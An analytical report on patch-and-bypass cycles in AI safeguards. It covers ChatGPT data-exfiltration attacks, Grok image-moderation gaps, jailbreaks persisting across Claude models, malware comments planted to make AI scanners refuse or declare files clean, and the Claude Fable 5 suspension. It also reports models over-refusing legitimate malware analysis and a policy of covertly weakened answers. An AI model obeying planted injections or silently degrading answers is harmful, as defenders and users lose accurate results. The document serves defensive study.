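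OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Dan Goodin's Ars Technica article reports that the fix restricted links further. Radware published the attack on 8 January 2026.

In both cases the publicity came after the patch. OpenAI spent about seven weeks on the ShadowLeak patch, with no public outcry that we know of, and the result was still narrow, so haste after bad publicity can't fully explain narrow patches. It may be easier to forbid one way of sending data than to identify all the others, especially when ChatGPT has to keep opening links for ordinary users.

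Radware was reacting to the August patch. It had about seven weeks between that patch and its September report, and it describes ZombieAgent as a way around a protection that already existed. It could conceivably have found both routes in June and withheld one, but nothing it has published suggests this.

A criminal would have had a similar opportunity. Anyone who read about ShadowLeak on 18 September could guess roughly what OpenAI had blocked, and the other route stayed open for another 89 days. It is hard to know whether anybody used it, because the data left from OpenAI's own servers and a victim's employer would have seen nothing unusual on its network.

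Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026), a customer advisory, calls AI companies' guardrails "largely rule-based and reactive". Radware has an interest in saying so because it sells protection for AI agents. The two attacks support the description for this part of ChatGPT, but they provide little evidence about the rest of OpenAI's defences.

### Grok's image tools

The public learned of OpenAI's patches only later, but it could follow xAI's patching of Grok almost step by step. Around the start of January 2026, many users complained that Grok was turning photographs of women and children into sexualized images. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post from Grok's account saying that the company was "urgently fixing" lapses in its safeguards.

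The 9 January restriction limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The theory was that people who had given their card details would be easier to identify if they misused the tool, but Fortune reported that experts, regulators and victims did not consider the restriction a solution. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) also reported the same day that the separate Grok app still generated images for people without a subscription.

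On 14 January, after a worldwide backlash, X announced broader curbs (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*, X said it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. The company also said it would block such images altogether where they were illegal.

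Elon Musk then asked people on X whether anyone could get past Grok's image moderation. The British government claimed vindication, and Ofcom, the country's media regulator, welcomed the change while continuing its investigation. But TechSpot reported that journalists at The Verge could still use X's apps and website to undress real women in pictures when they tested them in Britain, where the block was supposed to apply.

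Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026) describes the tests mentioned earlier, in which nine Reuters reporters found that the chatbot still made sexualized pictures in private conversations after Grok's public account had become more restrained. According to the Irish Examiner, the chatbot complied less often at the end of January than in the middle of the month. The tests included only 98 requests, so the drop could easily be chance and is weak evidence that xAI had tightened the chatbot in between.

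The curbs seem to have applied only to particular accounts, products and countries. An attacker trying to predict the next gap could have started with the announcements, since a promise about "the Grok account" suggests trying Grok somewhere else.

There is no evidence that anyone planned this in advance. The reporters reacted to each announcement by making straightforward requests to test the company's claims, rather than to produce the images for their own use. The public record doesn't show whether the people who had been making the images in early January stopped or moved to the private chatbot. If they moved, they too could have done so by trial and error.

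### Variants of patched software flaws

Software companies have a longer record of such cycles. Since 2014, Google has tracked zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a patch. Many turn out to be variants of previously reported flaws.

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
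| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The 2020 figures are from Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), and the others are from Stone (2022) and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). In eight of the 17 cases in 2022, attackers had already exploited the earlier flaw (seven in 2021 and one in 2020), so the vendor had reason to know that this kind of flaw was worth attacking.

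*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. It doesn't give the number of variants, so the totals don't show whether patches have become more thorough since 2022.

As in the AI cases, the usual cause is that vendors block the route the reported exploit took but leave the underlying flaw in place. One Apple patch, for example, checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. Some of the 2020 attacks differed from earlier ones by only a line or two of code.

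Some variants have causes other than a narrow patch. Developers of Apple's browser engine fixed a flaw in 2013 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Google gives several possible reasons for the rise in the share of variants since 2020: vendors may be patching less thoroughly, attackers may be using more variants, and defenders may have become better at catching them and recognizing them as variants.

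Project Zero, the Google team that produced the earlier counts, explains the pattern without assuming that attackers have foresight. Beer (2022), a member of the team, writes that "attackers will take the path of least resistance". If a small change to an old exploit works, they have no reason to look for a completely new flaw.

In the most suggestive case, one group exploited four very similar flaws in Internet Explorer between December 2018 and January 2020, using the same method each time. Microsoft's September 2019 patch failed to stop the exploit it was meant for. The company issued another patch in November that also covered a variant, but by January the group was exploiting a further variant.

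A group that expected narrow patches might well have kept a supply of variants ready. It might also have studied each patch for what it missed, and two months would probably have been enough time to do so. Stone adds that most researchers who find one flaw find several at the same time, so the group could have had spare exploits without ever thinking about Microsoft's response. The dates of the attacks alone can't show which of these happened.

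Keeping exploits in reserve is also risky. Google says that attackers and researchers increasingly find the same flaws independently, so a patch for one group's exploit may disable another group's. A jailbreaker who holds back a good technique faces a similar problem, because thousands of other people are also searching for jailbreaks.

Some attackers don't need a variant, because the patch hasn't reached their victims. In January 2022, ARM fixed a flaw in software for its graphics chips. Attackers were still exploiting the flaw against Samsung's browser that December, because the phones hadn't received the fix. Beer found the same delay with other ARM flaws on phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. A chatbot developer can avoid this delay by changing the one system that everybody uses. But xAI's restriction of 9 January left a somewhat similar gap, because it applied to Grok on X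 and not to the Grok app.

### Patches that held

It would be wrong to conclude from Google's figures that 41% of patches fail. The 41% is a share of the flaws that attackers exploited, and most patched flaws never appear in that count. Suppose that vendors released 2,000 patches and attackers found variants that got past 17 of them. All 17 would appear among the year's 41 zero-days, and the other 1,983 patches would not appear at all. The failure rate would be less than 1%. (The 2,000 is made up, since Google doesn't say how many patches there were.)

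The AI cases have the same problem. ZombieAgent became news because Radware got past OpenAI's patch. If Radware's researchers had tried and failed, they would have had little to announce. Reporters who found that Grok refused every request would still have had a story, since the public was already interested, though probably a less prominent one. A collection of publicized cycles will therefore contain many failed patches even if they are rare overall.

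Other omissions make defences look better than they are. Attackers who find a gap and keep quiet about it don't appear in the record either. Charrier and colleagues think that attackers have become better at hiding, and Google warns that a fall in the number of zero-days could mean only that defenders are slower to detect them. Developers also choose which of their results to publish. We know how well Anthropic's classifiers held up against paid testers because Anthropic reported it, and a company with a worse result might have disclosed less.

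The effect of a successful broad defence is sometimes visible in annual counts of zero-days. Web browsers accounted for 26 of the 69 zero-days that Google counted in 2021 and 15 of the 41 in 2022, but fewer than 10% of the 90 in 2025. By then, browser makers had added protections that make whole classes of flaws harder to exploit. Charrier and colleagues conclude that this hardening is working, although some of the fall could be because attackers have become better at hiding their exploits. Operating systems made up 44% of zero-days in 2025, up from 33% in 2023, so attackers may have switched to other targets, much as hijackers did after airports installed metal detectors.

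Anticipation would be particularly easy to miss in records like these. If an attacker has a replacement ready when the patch arrives, the attack hardly stops, and an outsider may conclude that the patch didn't work. An outsider would see much the same thing if the patch had in fact failed, as Microsoft's September 2019 patch did.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

One way to reduce the selection problem is to keep a list of every known attack and run the whole list against each new model, so that the attacks that fail get counted too. 0DIN, a company programme that pays people to report flaws in AI systems, does this with its catalogue of jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives the results for three of Anthropic's models:

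| Model | Known jailbreaks that still worked |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | At least 11 |

The count fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, and by up to 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. This is progress against known attacks. But 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 early, when Anthropic suspended the model in June 2026, so some untried jailbreaks might have worked. Hall expects the count to rise.

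The figures are also hard to compare with other results because Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks the catalogue contains, so we can't calculate a success rate. If the catalogue grew between tests, the counts understate the improvement. If 0DIN's researchers had told Anthropic about many of the jailbreaks, the company could have trained the later models to resist them, and the decline would mainly show that reporting works. The counts also give a jailbreak that produces a rude joke the same weight as one that helps with a serious cyberattack.

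A catalogue of old attacks also has the weakness of any static benchmark, since 0DIN did not adapt the attacks to each new model. 0DIN also did not measure how many harmless requests each model refused. Fable 5's unusually large safety margin may account for part of the improvement.

0DIN sells a scanner that performs this kind of test, so it benefits if companies worry about remaining jailbreaks. Hall nevertheless credits Anthropic with making each model harder to attack than the last, a claim the numbers support.

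The 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 were in the catalogue before the model came out, and 0DIN tried them unchanged, so they involved neither anticipation nor reaction. Someone with a large enough collection of old attacks doesn't need to predict the next patch, as long as at least one of them still works.

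## Malware written to make AI scanners refuse

In 2026, security companies found malware whose writers had added text that an AI scanner's safeguards would not let it discuss, apparently to make the scanner refuse.

### How a refusal can pass for a clean result

Many software teams now ask a language model to check suspicious files. A typical scanner tells the model to act as a malware analyst, pastes in the file and asks whether it is dangerous. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) explains that models are good at reading deliberately scrambled code, which fixed rules handle badly.

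The model also reads parts of the file that the computer ignores when it runs the program, such as comments, which programmers write as notes for human readers. A comment therefore can't change what a malicious program does, but it can act as a prompt injection against a scanner.

Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* distinguishes two ways a comment in malware can defeat an AI scanner. The comment may lead the model to report that the file is clean, or it may wrongly trigger the model's safeguards, so that the scanner gets no answer. A missing answer does harm only if the software around the model handles it badly. For example, a scanner that blocks only files the model calls "malicious" would let a file through if the model replied that it couldn't help.

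Attackers first tried to reassure AI scanners. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces this tactic to FRUITSHELL, a short malicious script with a comment telling AI systems that it was harmless. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. The team has collected 84 samples of malware that addresses AI scanners in some way. In its tests, the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time.

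### The Hades packages

The best-known attempt to cause refusals came in June 2026, in a campaign called Hades. The attackers published infected versions of packages, including several real tools for genetics research, on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The malware was a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' passwords and access keys and uses them to infect more packages. In *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, Socket, a company that monitors such libraries, counted 60 infected releases on PyPI.

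On 8 June, Raj (2026) described the planted text in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*. The malware's main file opened with 99 lines of comments made to look like a classified briefing and containing requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. The working code began on line 101.

Investigators disagreed about what the text was for. Raj thought it was meant to clutter the part of the file that AI tools see first. According to SC Media, Socket's researchers thought it was probably an attempt to trigger a refusal. StepSecurity reported instructions for models to ignore the code and declare the package clean. Raj and StepSecurity name the same version of the same package but give different descriptions of how the malware starts, so they may have examined different files. The campaign could well have used both kinds of text. At least some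 of it looks designed to trigger refusals, since the part that Raj reproduces asks for the sort of help that models are trained to withhold.

Nobody knows for certain who wrote the comment. Zscaler attributes the worm's earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP, but the full source code had been public since 12 May, so anyone could have added the comment to a copy.

### GuardBreaker

A second case involves espionage. The Slovak security company ESET found a request for help with a nuclear weapon, written as a comment in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. ESET named this technique GuardBreaker. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that delivers other malware.

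*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, Help Net Security's 31 August report on the discovery, says the group usually targets transport and energy. The group has also given Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, access to promising targets. The comment was therefore probably not an amateur's joke, although writing it required no skill.

ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences might include an AI system. The group's other recent attacks support this inference, because they included checks for well-known malware analysis tools running on the victim's computer. But ESET's evidence concerns the attackers' intent. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reports don't name any AI model or product that the comment defeated.

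Some malware tries to disable the scanner without relying on its safeguards. ESET mentions a JavaScript package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can read at once. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Mac malware that tries to make AI analysis show errors.

### One file, several scanners

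Cohen works for JFrog, a software company that tested a file from the same Shai-Hulud campaign on products people use. The file came from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, and began with text imitating classified documents about weapons. JFrog submitted it to chatbots, to models through APIs (the interfaces programmers use), to the coding agent Claude Code, and to a model running on a local computer.

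| Product | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Claude, in every setup tested | Blocked |
| Gemini, through its API | Blocked |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware |
| DeepSeek | Found the malware |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Found the malware |

The two Gemini results suggest that skill at reading code wasn't the deciding factor. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but over the API a guardrail outside the main model blocked Gemini's answer.

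In some of the blocked answers, JFrog could see the model begin to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail deleted the answer and replaced it with a refusal. For this file, a local model without a guardrail was therefore a better scanner than a capable model with one.

This was a test of a single file, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails. But in an earlier experiment, described in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) put text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons into a harmless program, and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't refuse to analyse it. He ran each version only once, his program contained no malware, and the planted text was different from JFrog's. Anthropic may also have changed its guardrails between his tests, which ended in early April, and JFrog's in June.

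Models can refuse to analyse malware even when it contains no text planted to make them refuse. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Counting vague answers as refusals, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the students' authorization, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. This could be a problem for automated scanners, whose instructions often say that they are authorized to analyse threats. Newer models may behave differently.

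A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may move on and report that it has finished. Cohen advises treating a refusal as an unfinished check and sending the file to a conventional scanner, a person or a sandbox (an isolated environment where the program can run without doing damage). *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026) adds that the scanner should record which text caused the refusal. If other tools also find something suspicious, the file should go to the front of the queue for human review.

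Attackers could also anticipate the rule that every refusal goes to a person, and put the same text in hundreds of harmless packages to keep the reviewers busy. ESET raises a related possibility, that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval and exploit the delay. This would resemble the attacks described earlier that slow guardrails down, except that the delay would come from human review. A developer could reduce the damage by running conventional checks on refused files first and sending people only those that still look suspicious.

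### When planted text backfires

The largest published test concerns text meant to reassure scanners. In March 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which runs other companies' programs on its network, found a script containing thousands of lines of notices telling AI reviewers that it was safe. The company then scattered similar notices through 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models to judge them, making 18,400 calls. Cloudflare doesn't name the models but classes three as frontier models and four as cheaper and faster.

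| Share of scripts detected | No notices | 20 notices | 1,000 notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier model 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier model 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper model 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper model 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper model 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper model 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% |

Twenty notices made almost no difference on average. They lowered one cheaper model's detection rate by 23 percentage points but made four others more likely to catch the malware. A thousand notices helped the defender with five of the seven models, because the repeated claims of innocence themselves looked suspicious.

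Cloudflare found that detection fell to 53% when the notices made up less than 1% of a file, and rose to about 98% or more when they made up over a quarter. Much of this difference probably comes from file size, because notices are likely to make up less than 1% of a file only if it is large, and the models missed most large files anyway. Without notices, they detected just 17.6% of scripts over three megabytes, compared with 94.1% of those under 100 kilobytes. Adding 20 notices lowered detection to 12.3% for the large scripts and raised it to 99.0% for the small ones. An attacker would therefore gain far more by burying the malware in a large amount of ordinary code than by telling the scanner it was safe.

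With a thousand notices, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of at least some of its calculations, so a scanner that let files through after such answers would do worse than in those results. A developer can prevent this by treating any reply in the wrong format like a refusal.

Cloudflare's results support another of Cohen's recommendations, which is to treat an attempt to manipulate the scanner as evidence against the file. Fetterman's team already searches for malware by looking for such attempts. The manipulative text has to be readable for a model to respond to it, so ordinary software can find it too. Some harmless programs also contain instructions for AI systems, particularly if they use AI themselves, so such text should lead to a closer look rather than automatic blocking.

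Cloudflare also suggests removing comments before the model sees a file. This would have removed the planted text from both Hades and GuardBreaker, but attackers can easily predict such a narrow patch and could put the text somewhere the program needs, such as in the names of its parts. Guzmán Lorenzo gave parts of two harmless programs misleading names, scrambled the code and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to unscramble it. The model kept the wrong names in all 13 basic runs. It also kept them in all 12 runs that tested different wordings of the request on one of the programs, including a warning that the names might be hostile. He didn't test whether misleading names can hide malware, and the model did correct names that sounded like malware. Cloudflare recommends replacing names with neutral ones before analysis, which would deal with this particular problem.

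### Whether a refusal let anyone in

None of the companies that investigated Hades or GuardBreaker has reported an infection that succeeded because an AI scanner refused to read a file. Raj found stolen data arriving in the attackers' GitHub account within 20 minutes after they published the packages, so Hades did have victims. But anyone who installed an infected package in that time could have become a victim, whether or not they used an AI scanner.

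The decoy didn't protect the packages for long. Within 30 minutes, PyPI had quarantined the six that Raj studied, after his employer, Endor Labs, reported them. The attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool that Python developers wouldn't normally use, a warning sign that the planted comment couldn't hide. JFrog's sample was also suspicious because it ran code during installation, even though it was supposed to contain only type definitions, which have no reason to run anything. Socket called the planted text "not a magical bypass", because scanners that follow fixed rules or observe a program's behaviour still work.

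Socket reports that its AI scanner caught one package from the campaign. But that package didn't include the file with the planted text, so the result doesn't show that the scanner could resist that text.

### Expecting a refusal

These cases are the clearest evidence from real attacks that an attacker anticipated how an AI defence would respond. A weapons request in a comment is useful to the attacker only if a model reads it, and a model's obvious response is to refuse.

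Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so attackers may have thought it worthwhile even if they expected few scanners to refuse and fewer still to let the file through. Some may not have thought about the scanners' response at all. The FRUITSHELL comment spread to nine unrelated scripts, and people could likewise copy a weapons comment because they had seen it in other malware. Once the technique became public, a copy was weaker evidence than the original that an attacker had anticipated the response.

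The attackers also relied on existing caution, since developers had trained models to refuse weapons requests long before Hades. No evidence links the planted text to a safeguard that a developer had tightened after a particular incident. Fable 5's unusually strict safeguards cannot have prompted the text, because the model launched on 9 June, the day after Raj described the decoy.

GuardBreaker came to light much later than Hades, so UAC-0099 could have learned from the earlier case, which had attracted much attention. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), for example, discussed Hades on 24 June. The group could also have noticed that some models had become stricter over the summer. ESET's account doesn't connect the script with either development, and a weapons request would have been a sensible choice even if the group had known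 of neither.

### Cautious models or careless pipelines

Cohen thinks making models more cautious gives attackers "a more reliable off switch". JFrog's test supports this, since only the guardrails stopped some of the models from reporting the malware. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can choose models that refuse nothing, while companies usually have to defend themselves with models that have safeguards.

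*A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* mainly blames how companies build their scanners. A chatbot should refuse a stranger's request for weapons advice, but a scanner's designer should expect malware to contain alarming text. The solution is to keep the scanned file separate from the model's instructions, run other tests alongside the model and never let the model decide alone. Fetterman and ESET recommend much the same. ESET and several other companies that describe these attacks sell security products, so they benefit if customers decide that one AI model isn't enough. However, JFrog's results give an independent reason to believe it.

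The second argument is stronger on the narrow question of how malware gets through. A refusal lets a file in only if the system accepts files without a verdict, and the system's owner can fix that without waiting for a developer to change the model. The same fix covers cases where the model gives no verdict for another reason, such as a file being too large to read.

Still, a better pipeline doesn't restore the analysis that the guardrail removed. The company has to rely on its other tools for the files an attacker most wants to hide, and if those tools can't read the scrambled code, a person has to. Developers of AI models therefore have some responsibility too. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give verified security workers access with fewer restrictions, but verifying users doesn't help the model tell a request from a file it is supposed to inspect. The programmes also concern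 cybersecurity, so they might not affect a guardrail on biological or nuclear weapons.

Relaxing that guardrail for anything presented as a file would let jailbreakers get requests past it by disguising them as malware samples. It might be safer to give more weight to the model's answer. An accurate report on the Hades file would describe stolen passwords and scrambled code without explaining how to build a weapon, so a guardrail could in principle allow the report while still blocking an answer to the planted request.

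## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the cost of tighter filters

In June 2026, a report about one jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all users for nearly three weeks. The model returned with a stricter filter that stopped the reported technique but also blocked ordinary programming work more often. Few patches are publicly documented in such detail, although most of the information comes from Anthropic.

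### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

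On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that contacted Fable 5 about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, according to his *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*.

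The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

### Two accounts of the bypass

The government's account is known mainly from secondhand reports. According to CNAS, officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". It issued the directive after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model.

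Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

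Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic gave her a copy. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her. In posts that Willison quotes, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code with planted flaws. She considered Fable 5's answers normal defensive work, since programmers need help finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes.

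More published evidence supports Anthropic's account, but that evidence covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and their technique may have been capable of more. If the technique also worked on difficult flaws that only Fable 5 could find, tests of weaker models on easy flaws wouldn't reveal the danger. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, considered the severity unresolved.

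The bypass wasn't the first jailbreak of Fable 5 either. CNAS notes that Anthropic's report on the model describes one by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute took hours to develop it for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer agentic tasks. Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

### How a safety margin limits a jailbreak

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

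- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which both criminals and professional testers do. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
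- **Benign use**, such as debugging. The classifiers aren't meant to block it but sometimes do.

The safety margin is the set of blocked requests in the last two categories. It protects against jailbreaks because disguising a harmful request to look only slightly safer may not be enough to get it through.

Suppose every request has a danger score from 0 to 100, and those above 70 could do real harm. A jailbreak makes any request look 15 points safer than it is. If the classifier blocks everything that appears to score above 65, the jailbreak works on requests with true scores of up to 80, some of which are harmful. If the classifier uses a wider margin and blocks everything that appears to score above 50, the jailbreak still fools it, but only for requests with true scores of up to 65, none of which are harmful. The drawback is that the classifier now also blocks honest users' requests that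 score between 50 and 65.

Real requests don't fall on a single scale, and a jailbreak may disguise one kind of danger far better than another. Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which reach only into the margin; narrow harmful ones, which obtain a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. The margin is most useful against minor jailbreaks. Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 publicly reported up to the end of June, including Amazon's, in this group.

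### What the patch achieved

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic gave no figure for that increase, so outsiders can't calculate how many harmless requests the classifier blocks for each attack it stops. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the company's claims without measuring either number. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. An attacker would care more about how well the classifier handles variants, and Anthropic didn't publish a figure for those.

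By Anthropic's account, the patch may have done little to hinder attackers. When the classifier blocked a request, the system passed it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, an attacker using Amazon's technique lost almost nothing, while programmers got a weaker model for some of their ordinary work. The patch could still have been worthwhile if the technique would have worked on harder flaws. It presumably also helped persuade the government to lift the controls, which mattered more to most users than a few extra false positives.

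An outside test conducted after Fable 5's return found its safeguards strong. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of their developers, measured how much it would cost to make four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that FAR.AI did not manage this with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test didn't compare the old classifier with the new one, so Fable 5's result may not be due to the patch.

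People whom Fable 5 turns away can also try models with weaker safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by its authors' company, Scale AI, using 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced a violation 44% of the time. Closed frontier models all did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

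Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives from its new cyber classifier, but it does not seem to have announced looser cyber filters. The only clear loosening since then has been in biology.

### The biology filters

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 because its tests suggested that the model could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. This filter was unrelated to Amazon's report. Making it very broad let the company release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise filter.

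On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that, in its tests, cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Users can now get answers about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by August was Opus 5.

Anthropic says it made the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones rather than just raising its threshold. A higher threshold would have let through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones. Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, added detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it on new examples.

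The company says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it published no false negative rate for either version. FAR.AI's test took place in July, so it can't show whether the update affected security. The effect may have been small, but the 85% figure measures only the benefit to users.

An attacker could have foreseen some loosening, because Anthropic had made clear that the broad filters were frustrating legitimate users and it was working on them. The detailed exceptions also give an attacker some idea of what a dangerous request would have to look like to get past the filters. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so the quality of the exceptions may matter more than their number.

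### Safeguards that users couldn't see

The cyber and biology safeguards notify users when they divert a request, but the safeguards for requests about developing advanced AI models originally didn't. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph about them in the 319-page system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model. When Fable 5 detected such a request, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

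Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized the next day, two days before the export order, and said it would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and programmers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

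*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguards. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

This argument is reasonable as far as attackers are concerned. An attacker learns from every visible block that an attempt has failed, and some automated attacks need little more than that. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that refines an attack using only the system's outward responses. A weakened answer, by contrast, looks like a success. Before trying anything else, the attacker has to judge whether the model could have given a better one, which may take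 an expert or an expensive experiment.

Secrecy is less useful against an attacker who has correctly guessed what the safeguard covers, because they can reword a request to avoid it, though they would still have trouble confirming the guess. Anthropic had also disclosed the safeguard's existence and subject in its system card. A competing AI company that suspected a weakened answer could ask another model the same question and compare the results.

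Honest users would have found it harder to cope. A researcher who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether it had been deliberately limited or was the best the model could do, and might have abandoned a good idea. Users also couldn't have reported false positives they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have lost one way of discovering its mistakes. Outsiders had no good way to check its claim that there were few false positives.

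Openness had a drawback, as Anthropic warned of more false positives when it made this change. This follows from its explanation, because a filter that attackers can probe needs a wider margin around whatever it protects.

Monitoring conversations after the model has answered avoids part of this conflict. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%.

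Because the assessment doesn't change the answer, an honest user loses nothing immediately if it is wrong, and an attacker isn't immediately alerted if it is right. But the attacker still gets the answer, so this approach, like the retraining that Peng and colleagues studied, works better against harms that take many conversations than against those that take one.

Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, and admitted that this harmed its relations with them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September the company introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention.

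### What an outsider could have foreseen

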